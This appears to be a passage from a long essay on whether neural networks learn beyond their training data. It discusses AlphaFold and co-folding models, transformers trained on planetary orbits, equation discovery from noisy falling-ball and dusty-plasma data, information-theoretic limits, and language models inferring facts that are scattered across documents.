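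Jumper and colleagues trained a network on PDB structures released by 30 April 2018. They then used a trained network to predict structures for 355,993 more sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from the PDB. Training on the PDB alone gave high accuracy, and adding the synthetic examples improved it considerably. Sutton's view that synthetic data is a mistake does not fit this case, where the data came from a network that had learned from measurements.

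### From the 2020 competition to 2026

Every two years, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) gives research groups the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public, which guards against the answers leaking into the training data. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures. In 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 Å), while the next best method's was 2.8 Å. On 3,144 protein chains that were newer than the training data and had no close template in it, AlphaFold 2's median error was 1.46 Å.

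The idea of an imitation ceiling hardly applies here, because the network learned from measured structures rather than experts' own predictions, and earlier programs built on physics or evolutionary statistics usually fell far short of experimental accuracy. Any limit imposed by the training data would come from the quality and coverage of the measurements.

Progress since then has been uneven. CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026) describes a second jump in 2022, for complexes of several proteins, and signs of a plateau in 2024. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, which covers the 2024 round, calls fold prediction nearly solved for single domains, which are parts of a protein that each fold as a unit. Entrants missed none of these folds. The weak areas CASP still lists include antibodies bound to their targets, small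 molecules bound to proteins, RNA, and proteins with few known relatives.

At the 2026 round in Rome, a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin placed first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that the team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their candidate structures. Predicted structures now far outnumber measured ones. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offers more than 260 million predictions, and the research organisation Biohub (2026) has published an atlas of 1.1 billion. Biohub's atlas is built on a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences instead of human language.

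A December 2026 benchmark gives some idea of how much the specialised training contributes. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested how well 12 general-purpose coding agents could predict the structures from CASP's 2024 round without calling on other neural networks. Scores ran from 0 to 100 and reflected how many amino acids the prediction placed close to their measured positions. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 56.9 with access to databases of sequences and structures and 24.1 without it. With the databases, agents scored nearly as high as AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's 2024 successor to AlphaFold 2, on proteins with close templates, but less than half as high where a search found no template. The agents also worked under fixed time limits and differ from AlphaFold in design, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that training on measured structures supplied an ability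 that general training had not.

### An approximate energy function

Accurate predictions do not show what the network learned. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that AlphaFold 2 does not derive structures from a compact symbolic theory of folding. It could have learned only to translate patterns in related sequences into shapes. In a cell, however, a protein folds without using information from related sequences. It tends towards a shape with low free energy, which depends on its own sequence and the forces between atoms. A program that could calculate this energy could in principle find the right shape from the sequence alone, although the number of possible shapes is astronomical.

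In *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) argue that AlphaFold 2 learned an approximate energy function and needs related sequences mainly to find the right region to search. To test this, they gave the network a sequence and, in place of a template, one candidate shape, called a decoy. They withheld all related sequences, blanked out the decoy's amino acids and removed most of its side-chain detail (side chains are the parts that distinguish one amino acid from another). They then multiplied the network's two confidence scores by a measure of how closely its output matched the decoy.

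The test covered 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each. The score ranked the decoys in nearly the same order as their true accuracy, with an average rank correlation of 0.925, where 1 means identical order. DeepAccNet, a network built for this task, reached 0.831, and the hand-designed energy function of the program Rosetta reached 0.760. AlphaFold 2 could therefore distinguish good structures from bad ones, even though its own predictions were poor when it had neither related sequences nor a decoy, averaging 0.408 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

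Part of this result might come from AlphaFold having memorized its training proteins. Roney and Ovchinnikov therefore repeated the test on proteins from the 2020 competition, which were newer than the training data, and AlphaFold outperformed every ranking method entered in that competition. They also used one copy of AlphaFold to generate shapes and another to score them. This search substantially improved the predictions for 50 of 123 proteins without any related sequences.

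Two other findings fit their account. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy falls sharply when fewer than about 30 related sequences are available, but that having more than about 100 adds little, as one would expect if the sequences only guide the early search. *In silico evolution of globular protein folds from random sequences* describes a protein evolved in a computer simulation, with a fold not seen in nature. AlphaFold 3's average confidence in its prediction was 41.6 out of 100 from the protein's sequence alone and 95.9 when it also had related sequences from the simulation. The jump shows how much the network's search depends on such sequences, although high confidence is not a measurement of the structure.

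Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" loosely to mean a function that has its best value near the natural structure and generally follows how likely a sequence is to take a given shape. They do not claim that the network calculates the energy a physicist would measure. Such a function could work well for natural proteins but fail for proteins that evolution would never have kept.

### Altered binding sites

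Researchers found failures of this kind when they deliberately changed proteins. Many drugs are small molecules that work by fitting into a pocket on a protein, called the binding site. Co-folding models, the best known of which is AlphaFold 3, predict the protein's shape and the small molecule's position together. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1.

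Their main example was CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP has a strong negative charge, and positively charged amino acids help hold it in place. Masters and colleagues tried three sets of replacements for all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch ATP. They also ran physics simulations to estimate how often ATP would remain bound.

| New amino acids in the binding site | Simulated probability of binding | Predictions of the four models |
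|---|---|---|
| None (natural protein) | 0.61 | All place ATP in the site |
| Glycine, which has almost no side chain | 0.42 | All keep ATP in the same position |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water | 0.00 | Two leave ATP entirely in the site, and the others stay biased towards it |
| Amino acids with opposite properties | 0.00 | ATP stays in the original site |

The glycine test is weak evidence of failure because, according to the simulation, ATP would still bind fairly often. The other two tests are much stronger evidence. Several predicted structures had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

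CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so Masters and colleagues repeated the tests on a complex that was not in it, an inhibitor bound to MEK1. Three of the four models again put the molecule in nearly its original position after every change. The fourth had failed to place it correctly even in the natural protein. The researchers then altered the binding sites of 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. After each kind of change, more than half of the molecules that AlphaFold 3 had placed correctly in the natural proteins stayed in the same position.

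The models did respond to some changes. In one series, Masters and colleagues gradually blocked the groups through which glucose binds to an enzyme. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom moved the sugar out of its pocket step by step, though not far. Chai-1 moved it out after the first change. Masters and colleagues treat this as a strength, but their simulation still gave an 81% chance of binding at that point. When Masters and colleagues replaced ATP's negative groups with positive ones, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the molecule partly out of the site, but only once it had gained several positive charges.

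Masters and colleagues' explanation is that changing a few amino acids hardly affects the search for related sequences and templates, so the network receives nearly the same supporting data and makes nearly the same prediction. The kind of training data probably matters too. In nature, belonging to a family of ATP-binding proteins and having a working ATP site almost always go together, because evolution removes proteins that lose the site. A network trained on natural proteins can therefore use family membership as a shortcut and still predict well. Altering the site is an intervention that can leave a protein in the family without a working site. Structural archives also contain many records of molecules that bound to a protein and few of molecules that failed to.

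These tests do not directly contradict Roney and Ovchinnikov, who tested an earlier network on protein folding, keeping a sequence fixed and varying the shape. Masters and colleagues instead changed the sequence and asked whether a molecule would still bind. A network could rank shapes well for natural sequences and still be insensitive to the few amino acids that hold a drug in place. Networks trained on orbits have a similar weakness, since they can predict a planet's path without having learned the law of gravity.

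### Targets unlike the training data

Standard benchmarks can hide this weakness. According to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, a study of an important family of drug targets, AlphaFold 3 placed 80.5% of small molecules within 2 Å of their measured position on one common benchmark, and 93.2% when told which pocket to use. The study also raises the concern that such benchmarks overlap with the training data. Isomorphic Labs (2026), the drug-discovery company that developed AlphaFold 3 with Google DeepMind, acknowledges that later benchmarks showed a gap in accuracy on structures unlike the training examples.

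That gap has narrowed. Runs N' Poses is a benchmark that tests how well models predict complexes unlike their training data, and on the least similar ones, Isomorphic Labs' newer system, IsoDDE, more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy. From the sequence of the protein cereblon alone, IsoDDE also located a hidden pocket that experimenters had only recently discovered. The company has not shared the system, and Scientific American reports that developers of open-source tools have to guess how it works. For antibodies bound to their targets, Portfolio's *Küszöbön az újabb tudományos áttörés* (2026) gives success rates of 47.9% for AlphaFold 3, 75.6% for IsoDDE and 79.1% for NovaAtom-Lite, a model from a company of about 15 people.

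Better results on unfamiliar complexes are evidence that these networks do more than look up their nearest training example. They do not show whether the newer systems would pass the altered-site tests, because such benchmarks contain only complexes that really form. Designing new proteins is a harder test because it involves sequences that evolution has not produced. Biohub used its structure predictor to design proteins that attach to five targets important in cancer and immunology. The designs that passed laboratory tests bound strongly and had little similarity to sequences in public databases. At least some of what these networks learn from existing proteins therefore applies to new ones.

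### Learning from experiments and choosing them

People chose and ran every experiment behind AlphaFold's training data. The blogger Sarah Constantin argues that such models depend on data human scientists collected, and cannot fairly be called AI scientists until they are part of a loop that includes physical experiments. She accepts that they can find connections no person has found. In her view, once a system can suggest experiments, receive the results and try again, one of the most important differences in principle between AI and people disappears.

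The objection is right that AlphaFold doesn't choose experiments, but choosing experiments is a different ability from learning from their results. Johannes Kepler learned the shape of the planets' orbits largely from Tycho Brahe's observations, while a robot that works through a fixed list of chemical mixtures runs experiments without learning anything. AlphaFold's weights changed in response to measured structures, and it then predicted structures that nobody had published. This refutes the data claim for AlphaFold, and also the outcome claim if learning from recorded outcomes counts.

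Constantin also argues that a learner needs experiments to find causes and not just correlations. Someone does have to intervene, but it need not be the learner. A doctor can learn that a drug works by reading about a randomised trial that other people ran. Similarly, a co-folding model could train on measurements of deliberately damaged binding sites, including cases where nothing bound, if researchers made and recorded enough of them.

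Choosing which tests to run makes learning far more efficient. Suppose a protein loses its shape above some temperature, which is equally likely to be anywhere in a given range. A researcher who always tests the middle of the remaining range narrows it to 1/1,024 of its original width in ten tests. Ten tests at random temperatures narrow it to about a sixth on average, and matching the researcher would take roughly 2,000. A learner given data chosen for other purposes is in a similar position to one given the results of random tests.

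It also inherits gaps from other people's choices about what to measure. Researchers tend to measure proteins that matter to medicine and that their instruments can handle, and CASP's list of weak areas includes several for which measurements or related sequences are scarce. At present people decide how to fill such gaps. In August 2026, for example, the OpenBind project released 717 new structures of proteins with small molecules attached. *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, 2026) describes them as a way to test co-folding models. A system that could recognise its own weak spots could request the measurements itself, as the software in some automated laboratories already does on a smaller scale.

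Constantin also notes that an archive of solved structures contains little information about the crystals that never grew or the samples that fell apart, although experimenters learn much of their craft from such failures. She would want a machine to have detailed sensor records of how physical work goes wrong, as well as the clean results left after people fix the problems. AlphaFold could predict structures without that knowledge, but a system that had to produce the measurements would need it.

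## Laws of motion: what networks infer from recorded trajectories

Nobody has a short formula for how a protein folds, so it is hard to tell whether a network has learned the real rule or a substitute that works on natural proteins. Moving bodies are an easier test because physicists often know the rule. Johannes Kepler found in the early 1600s that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which described the orbits but did not explain them. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from his laws of motion and a law of gravitation,

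F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law covers tides, comets and falling apples. A network trained on recorded orbits could predict them in Kepler's way without getting as far as Newton's.

### A network that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on simulated orbits. They generated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded positions at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token, so the network learned to predict the next position as a language model predicts the next word.

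The network's R² was above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen. R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For predictions one step ahead, the network's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is. For predictions a hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

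### The inductive bias probe

Any learner that generalises from a few examples must favour some patterns over others, and this preference is its inductive bias. Someone who knows Newton's mechanics and sees a few values of an unfamiliar quantity will check whether it depends on masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that had learned the mechanics should have the same preference. Their inductive bias probe tests for it as follows:

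1. The researchers choose a theory and list the variables that make up a system's state. For orbits these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. They invent many small tasks whose answers depend only on the state. Vafa and colleagues made 100 tasks of 100 examples each, in which the answer was a weighted sum of the state variables.
3. They fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each task, which means training it further on the new examples.
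4. Each copy predicts the answers for other sequences.
5. For every pair of sequences, the researchers measure how close the predictions are across all the copies.
6. They repeat the procedure with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state, and check whether the network and the oracle treat the same pairs as similar.

For orbits, the measure in step 5 is

I(x, x′) = −average over tasks D of [m_D(x) − m_D(x′)]²,

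where m_D(x) is the prediction for sequence x by the copy trained on task D. Suppose two planets are in nearly the same state. If the copies predict 0.50 and 0.52 for them on one task and 0.10 and 0.11 on another, I is −0.00025, close to its maximum of zero. If they predict 0.5 and 0.9, then 0.1 and 0.6, I is about −0.2, and the network is treating two nearly identical situations as unrelated.

The transformer did poorly. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in very similar ones.

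Vafa and colleagues found a likely explanation in the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always proposed legal moves, but when fine-tuned to reconstruct the board they often got squares wrong. The wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the true one, so the networks had learned as much about the board as their training task required. A network that scores poorly on this probe can still have learned something useful for other tasks. Training on move lists raised a transformer's accuracy at judging which colour had more tiles from 75% to 96%.

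### Five samples, five formulas

Vafa and colleagues also tested directly whether the orbit network had learned gravity. They fine-tuned it on the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. To five samples of these predictions, which they call galaxies, they applied symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers.

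| Sample | Formula that fits the predicted force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. Each galaxy was a new random sample of predictions from the same fine-tuned network, so the different formulas are not evidence that the network learned five laws of gravity. More probably, its predictions follow no compact law and the search fitted different accidental patterns in each sample. The search did recover Newton's law in all five samples from an oracle's predictions, but the oracle had an easier task because it received the masses and distances that the network had to infer. When Vafa and colleagues trained a new network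 on pairs of bodies with similar masses, the search returned another wrong law, m₁/exp(r).

They also tested three leading language models of mid-2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text contained plenty of physics. Each model received a planet's coordinates at 450 times, with the sun at the origin, and the strength of the force at ten of those times. It had to predict the other 440 values, which the prompt called "outcomes" without saying they were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Symbolic regression on them confirmed this, although it gave simpler formulas than it had for the orbit network.

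The masses do not change within one system, so a model can solve the task from a single known force F₀ at distance r₀, using F₀(r₀/r)² for the force at any other distance r. In the sample prompt, the force is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵ when the planet is 27.0 units from the sun, so it should be 3.23 × 10⁻⁵ at the last time step, when the distance is 25.6. The models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, but they did not reliably recognise that unlabelled numbers obeyed it. The test covered only five solar systems and is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

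### Replies that recover Newtonian structure

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the network. Each of the 7,000 bins starts as a random list of numbers, so the network has to learn from data which bins are close together. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, the bins' learned positions predicted the true coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds. With positions this imprecise, the network cannot work out distances accurately, let alone a force that depends on their square.

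Liu and colleagues therefore entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers. But this let small errors grow as the network built on its own predictions, until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network more robust to such errors.

The network now predicted well, but it did so as Kepler had, by fitting an ellipse to the orbit. When it could use 100 past positions, a linear readout (a weighted sum of its internal activity) gave the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When Liu and colleagues let it use only the two latest positions, the R² rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

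Newton's mechanics explains why two positions favour the force. For a short time step Δt,

xₜ₊₁ ≈ 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁ + a Δt²,

where x is the planet's position and a is its acceleration, the force divided by the planet's mass. The terms 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁ continue the motion in a straight line. A network with only two positions has no long curve to extend, and it needs the acceleration to do better than a straight line.

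Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's equation needs exactly two, though they call their assumptions minimal since none of them mentions gravity. Their simulated stars also all had the same mass, whereas the masses in the original data varied tenfold. The same two positions lead to a sharper bend around a heavier star, so a network would need at least a third position to infer the mass, and the remedy would not work unchanged on the original problem.

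In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to the test instead. They argue that fine-tuning can destroy the physics a network has already learned, because it changes the weights. They repeated the orbit experiment with the weights frozen, training only a linear readout. The readout recovered a force with inverse-square scaling in systems outside the range of the training data, with a correlation above 0.90, compared with about 0.05 after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned network had discarded quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as mass.

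The disagreement is partly about standards. Liu and colleagues regard an R² of about 0.9 for the force as only partial success, while Internò and colleagues count a correlation above 0.90 as recovery. Vafa and colleagues point out that a readout can find information the network never uses. The researcher also has to know in advance which quantity to look for. The results are compatible if the original network contained a rough signal of the force that ordinary fine-tuning did not build on. That would still be a practical failure, because fine-tuning is a common way to adapt a network to a new task.

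Other researchers have built in more physics or changed the training objective. Vafa and colleagues note that Lemos and co-authors recovered the law of gravitation in 2023 with a network that had Newton's laws of motion built in. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) build in no physics. They train a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token, which encourages it to form a compact summary of the past. They report gains in world modelling and planning, but such a summary does not necessarily represent forces.

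### How noise produces a false force

Unlike simulated orbits, real recordings contain measurement errors. In *Discovery of Physics from Data*, de Silva, Higdon and colleagues (2019) used hand-held iPad videos, shot at 15 frames a second, of balls falling about 35 metres from a bridge in Vancouver. The balls included a golf ball, a baseball, basketballs and perforated plastic whiffle balls.

Their method, SINDy, starts from a library of possible terms, in this case products of height x and velocity v up to the third degree. It fits the acceleration as a weighted sum of these terms, deletes those with small weights and repeats until a short equation remains. A video does not show acceleration directly, so the researchers have to estimate it from successive heights:

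a ≈ (xₜ₊₁ − 2xₜ + xₜ₋₁) / Δt²

At 15 frames a second, dividing by Δt² means multiplying by 225, so independent errors of 1 cm in the heights would cause a typical error of about 5.5 m/s² in the acceleration, more than half of the 9.8 m/s² due to gravity. De Silva and colleagues smoothed the heights first, which reduces this error but does not remove it.

Most of the equations fitted to individual balls contained a force that depended on the ball's height, although no such force matters over 35 metres. The false term was hard to reject because the data were noisy, and it was plausible because height and speed are closely related in a single drop. A ball that falls from rest with little air resistance obeys v² = 2g(h − x), where x is its height, h is its starting height and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A term in height can therefore stand in for air resistance proportional to v². Drops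 from several heights would help to separate the two.

De Silva and colleagues removed the false force by requiring the equations for all ten balls to use the same terms. The resulting equations contained only a constant and a term proportional to velocity. Even then, the constant, which represents gravitational acceleration and should be the same for every ball, ranged from −6.71 to −9.81 m/s². For several balls the velocity term had the wrong sign, implying that air would speed up their fall. The v² term that textbooks give for air resistance at these speeds was missing.

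### Forces in a dusty plasma

*Can machine learning learn new physics?* (Smith, 2020) describes a workshop on whether machine learning can discover new physics or whether people have to put it in by hand. Its organiser, Ilya Nemenman, a theoretical physicist at Emory University, and his colleagues later combined elements of both in *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* (Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues, 2023). They trained networks on laboratory recordings of dusty plasma, an ionised gas containing charged specks of solid matter. The journal PNAS published the study in 2025 and later awarded it a Cozzarelli Prize, according to Emory University's *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics* (2026).

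The specks were plastic spheres about a hundredth of a millimetre across, floating above an electrode in thin argon gas. Each carried a negative charge of about 10,000 electrons, so they mostly repelled each other. Positive ions streamed down past each sphere at more than 2 km a second and formed a wake beneath it, which attracted other spheres. Yu and colleagues tracked every sphere in three dimensions, 200 times a second, by filming the chamber as they swept a sheet of laser light through it.

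The five experiments analysed had 9 to 18 particles each. Smaller groups tended to form rotating crystals, in which the distances between particles barely change, so recordings of them contain little information about how a force depends on distance.

The model describes the horizontal motion of each particle i with Newton's second law:

aᵢ = Σⱼ fᵢⱼ + eᵢ − γᵢvᵢ

Here aᵢ is the particle's acceleration and vᵢ its velocity. Three networks, trained together, estimate the other quantities, with all forces divided by the particle's mass:

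- The interaction network estimates fᵢⱼ, the force from particle j, using the particles' horizontal separation, heights and sizes.
- The environment network estimates eᵢ, the force from the surrounding electric fields and ion flow, using the particle's position and size.
- The drag network estimates γᵢ, the resistance of the gas, using only the particle's size.

Yu and colleagues did not know the sizes in advance, so they used each particle's average height instead, because heavier particles float lower. They also avoided the noise problem that affected the falling balls. They multiplied the recorded position x by a smooth function w, which falls to zero at both ends of a short time window, and used the identity

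∫ x″ w dt = ∫ x w″ dt,

where two primes mean a second derivative with respect to time. The right-hand side requires the second derivative only of w, which is known exactly, and not of the noisy recording.

To test the model, the researchers split each recording into ten parts and predicted the accelerations in each part after training on the other nine. The average R² ranged from 0.991 to 0.996 across the five experiments. The paper explains that an R² of 0.99 corresponds to an average error of about 10%. Nemenman's description of the forces as more than 99% accurate, in Emory University's *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in Dusty Plasma* (2025), therefore should not be read as an error below 1%.

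The model showed that the forces between two particles are often not equal and opposite. For two nearly identical particles at slightly different heights, one force was about twice the other at the shortest distance. When the height difference was larger, the upper particle attracted the lower one but was repelled by it. Newton's third law still holds, because the particles also exchange momentum with the ions. Theorists had already predicted such forces, and the advance was to measure in detail how they vary.

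The results also corrected two standard assumptions. In the simplest theory, a particle's charge is proportional to its radius, and therefore to the cube root of its mass. Yu and colleagues found that charge grew as mass to a power between 0.30 and 0.80, depending on the gas pressure. A particle with eight times the mass would have twice the charge in theory, but more than five times at the upper end of that range. The second assumption is that the screening length, the distance over which the force fades, depends only on the plasma. In one experiment, it differed by almost a factor of three between a pair of small particles and a pair of large ones.

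Errors in the separate forces could cancel out and still leave a good fit to the total acceleration. Yu and colleagues therefore estimated each particle's mass both from its drag and from its interactions, and the estimates agreed. They also ran the method on a simulation in which all particles had a screening length of 0.8 mm. It returned values between 0.48 and 0.52 mm, which were too low but nearly the same for every pair. The method can thus get the screening length wrong, but it did not produce a large false dependence on particle size.

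Yu and colleagues supplied a great deal of physics. They assumed Newton's second law, forces that act between pairs and add up, drag proportional to velocity, and interactions that depend on height but not on a pair's horizontal position. They did not specify how the forces vary with distance, height or size, or require them to be equal and opposite. Emory University reports that the design took more than a year of weekly meetings, though the finished model runs on a desktop computer. The networks produced numerical forces rather than a formula, so people fitted a known equation for electrical repulsion in a plasma to obtain charges and screening lengths.

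The corrections came from measurements and contradicted what physicists commonly assumed, so the networks were not re-encoding human-generated data. The study is weaker evidence against the concept claim, since mass, charge and screening length were all existing ideas.

### Predicting well and having the law

Accurate prediction is enough as long as new cases resemble the old ones. In Liu and colleagues' work, the network that fitted ellipses even predicted long stretches of an orbit better than the one that computed forces, because it used many past positions, which reduces the effect of noise.

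The difference appears when something that was constant in the data changes. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius r and its star suddenly loses half its mass. The planet's speed is √(GM/r), where M is the star's original mass. This equals the speed needed to escape from a star of mass M/2, √(2G(M/2)/r), so the planet escapes. A network that only extends the curve through the planet's past positions would keep it on the circle, but one that had learned how force depends on mass could predict the escape, even if its training data included no star losing mass. Liu and colleagues speculate that generalising this far requires learning the mechanism.

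The falling balls show the same thing with real data. De Silva and colleagues compared four equations of increasing complexity, all of which fitted the recorded drops fairly well. When they extended the predictions to 15 seconds, the equations diverged after six or seven seconds, and the most complicated one for the golf ball went to minus infinity.

A formula that looks correct can also fail outside the conditions in which its data were recorded. Yu and colleagues could infer the interactions only for particles less than 1.2 mm apart, and they tested their model on other parts of the same recordings, not on a plasma with a new gas or a different electrode. Recorded trajectories may never include the change in conditions that would distinguish a law from another formula that fits the data, just as the natural proteins did not prevent networks from using a shortcut. Someone then has to make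 that change, or the learner has to be able to choose its own trajectories.

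## Scientific text: predicting experimental results from what was written before

Language models train mostly on sentences rather than on measurements such as recordings of orbits and plasmas. If a model can only rearrange those sentences, it should never produce a correct fact that none of them states. A theorem from information theory seems to support this view. Researchers have tested the view by hiding facts across thousands of documents and by asking models to forecast experiments whose results they had not seen.

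### The data processing inequality

Let W be some feature of the world, X the text that people have written, and Y anything that a program computes from X without further access to W. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, state the data processing inequality as

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W),

where I is mutual information, the measure of dependence that also picks out linked positions in related proteins. Training a network is one way of computing something from text. A model trained only on text therefore cannot contain more information about the world than the text does.

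This rules out some discoveries. If every text would read the same whether a distant planet had two moons or three, no amount of training or reasoning on those texts will reveal the number. But a text can determine a fact without stating it. If a book gives 8,051 as the product of two primes, a reader who tries one prime after another will find 83 × 97. The inequality still holds, because the factors follow from the product. The limit also moves when new data arrive, because a model that reads the result of yesterday's experiment is working from more than its training text.

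Mutual information takes no account of how hard a computation is. By that standard AlphaZero's weights contain almost nothing beyond the rules of the game and the training program, both of which are short, although AlphaZero plays better than any person. Finzi and colleagues therefore propose a measure for learners with limited computing power, which they call epiplexity. Among all programs P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, they take the one that minimises

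|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

|P| is the length of the program in bits. The second term is the average number of further bits needed to write down the data with the program's help. Epiplexity is the length of the best program, and represents the structure that a learner can extract in the time allowed. The second term measures what still looks random to that learner. A million coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes them as well as any other and leaves a million random bits. A million alternating zeros and ones have almost none either, because a short program accounts for everything.

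In one of their experiments, the network was like a scientist who sees an effect but not the whole cause. A program generated 32 random bits and applied a simple rule to them four times. The network received all but h of the starting bits and had to predict the result. The program needed only the rule to produce the data, but to predict it well, the network had to work out which of the 2ʰ possible hidden patterns (1,024 for ten hidden bits) fit the part of the result already revealed. The networks learned to do this when h was small, though the computing power they needed grew exponentially with h. In an easier version, they learned to estimate hidden probabilities from the sequence they were predicting, which the program generating the data never did.

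The order of the data also affects what a network learns. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on the same chess games written in two ways. When the final position came before the moves, the games were harder to predict, but the networks extracted more structure. These networks later did as well at chess puzzles as those trained on the other order, and better at judging which side was ahead.

These experiments show that a learner can acquire procedures other than those that produced its data. However, they used artificial data and games, and Finzi and colleagues caution that high epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure will be useful for any particular task.

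### Predicting what nature decided

Similarly, the author of a scientific paper's results section only has to report what happened, but a model that predicts the section from the methods has to anticipate it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made this argument about GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). His examples include news reports of events that nobody could have foreseen, and lists that give a product followed by its two prime factors, which are easy to write by multiplying the primes but hard to predict.

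Predicting experimental results correctly lowers the training loss. Suppose the next word in a paper is either "increased" or "decreased". A model that rates the two as equally likely adds 0.69 to the loss, while a model that gives the correct word a probability of 90% adds only 0.11. Training favours the second model even if no expert could have made the same prediction. The chess models that outplayed the people they copied needed many players whose errors cancelled out. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on such averaging, because the experiment determined the result regardless of what the author expected.

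Yudkowsky also wrote that the training task is harder than being a human. One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* replied that people also face prediction tasks with no upper limit, such as anticipating what their eyes will see next. Others objected that a demanding task does not ensure that a real network will master it. Yudkowsky answered that he was rebutting the narrower idea that a system trained on human text need not learn anything people cannot do. He is right to reject that idea, but only experiments can establish how well real networks learn to predict.

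### Facts scattered over many documents

People have also found unstated facts in published papers. In *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986), the information scientist Don Swanson compared two groups of medical papers that hardly cited each other. One group reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and its platelets less likely to clump. The other reported that people with Raynaud's disease, whose fingers and toes lose circulation in the cold, often have unusually viscous blood. Swanson inferred from these papers alone that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, but testing the idea required a clinical trial. A small trial in 1989 found that fish oil helped patients with the primary form of the disease tolerate cold.

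Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, used about 3.3 million abstracts to train a program to represent each word as a list of 200 numbers, so that words used in similar contexts had similar lists. They then ranked materials by how close their lists were to the list for "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn differences in temperature into electricity. To test the method, they trained it only on abstracts from before a given year and picked the 50 highest-ranked materials that nobody had yet studied as thermoelectrics. On average, researchers were eight times as likely to study these within five years as to study a random unstudied material. This is evidence that the abstracts contained useful hints, but the method may have partly predicted what researchers would find interesting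 rather than what would work.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested a case where they knew the hidden fact. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and five places with code names such as "City 50337" (Paris). The distance from one known city puts the unknown place somewhere on a circle, a second distance leaves at most two points, and a third usually decides between them. No single document contained enough information to locate a place. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, and Treutlein and colleagues added noise to the distances so they would not exactly match figures the model had memorised.

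After about 5,000 examples per place, the models predicted new distances to faraway cities with an average error of 283 km. They also gave the right answer more often than a baseline that controlled for guessing when asked which country City 50337 was in or what people commonly ate there. They had received no examples of such questions and wrote out no reasoning before answering. In other tasks, models trained on single coin flips could report whether a coin was biased, and models trained on input-output pairs could write down the function relating them.

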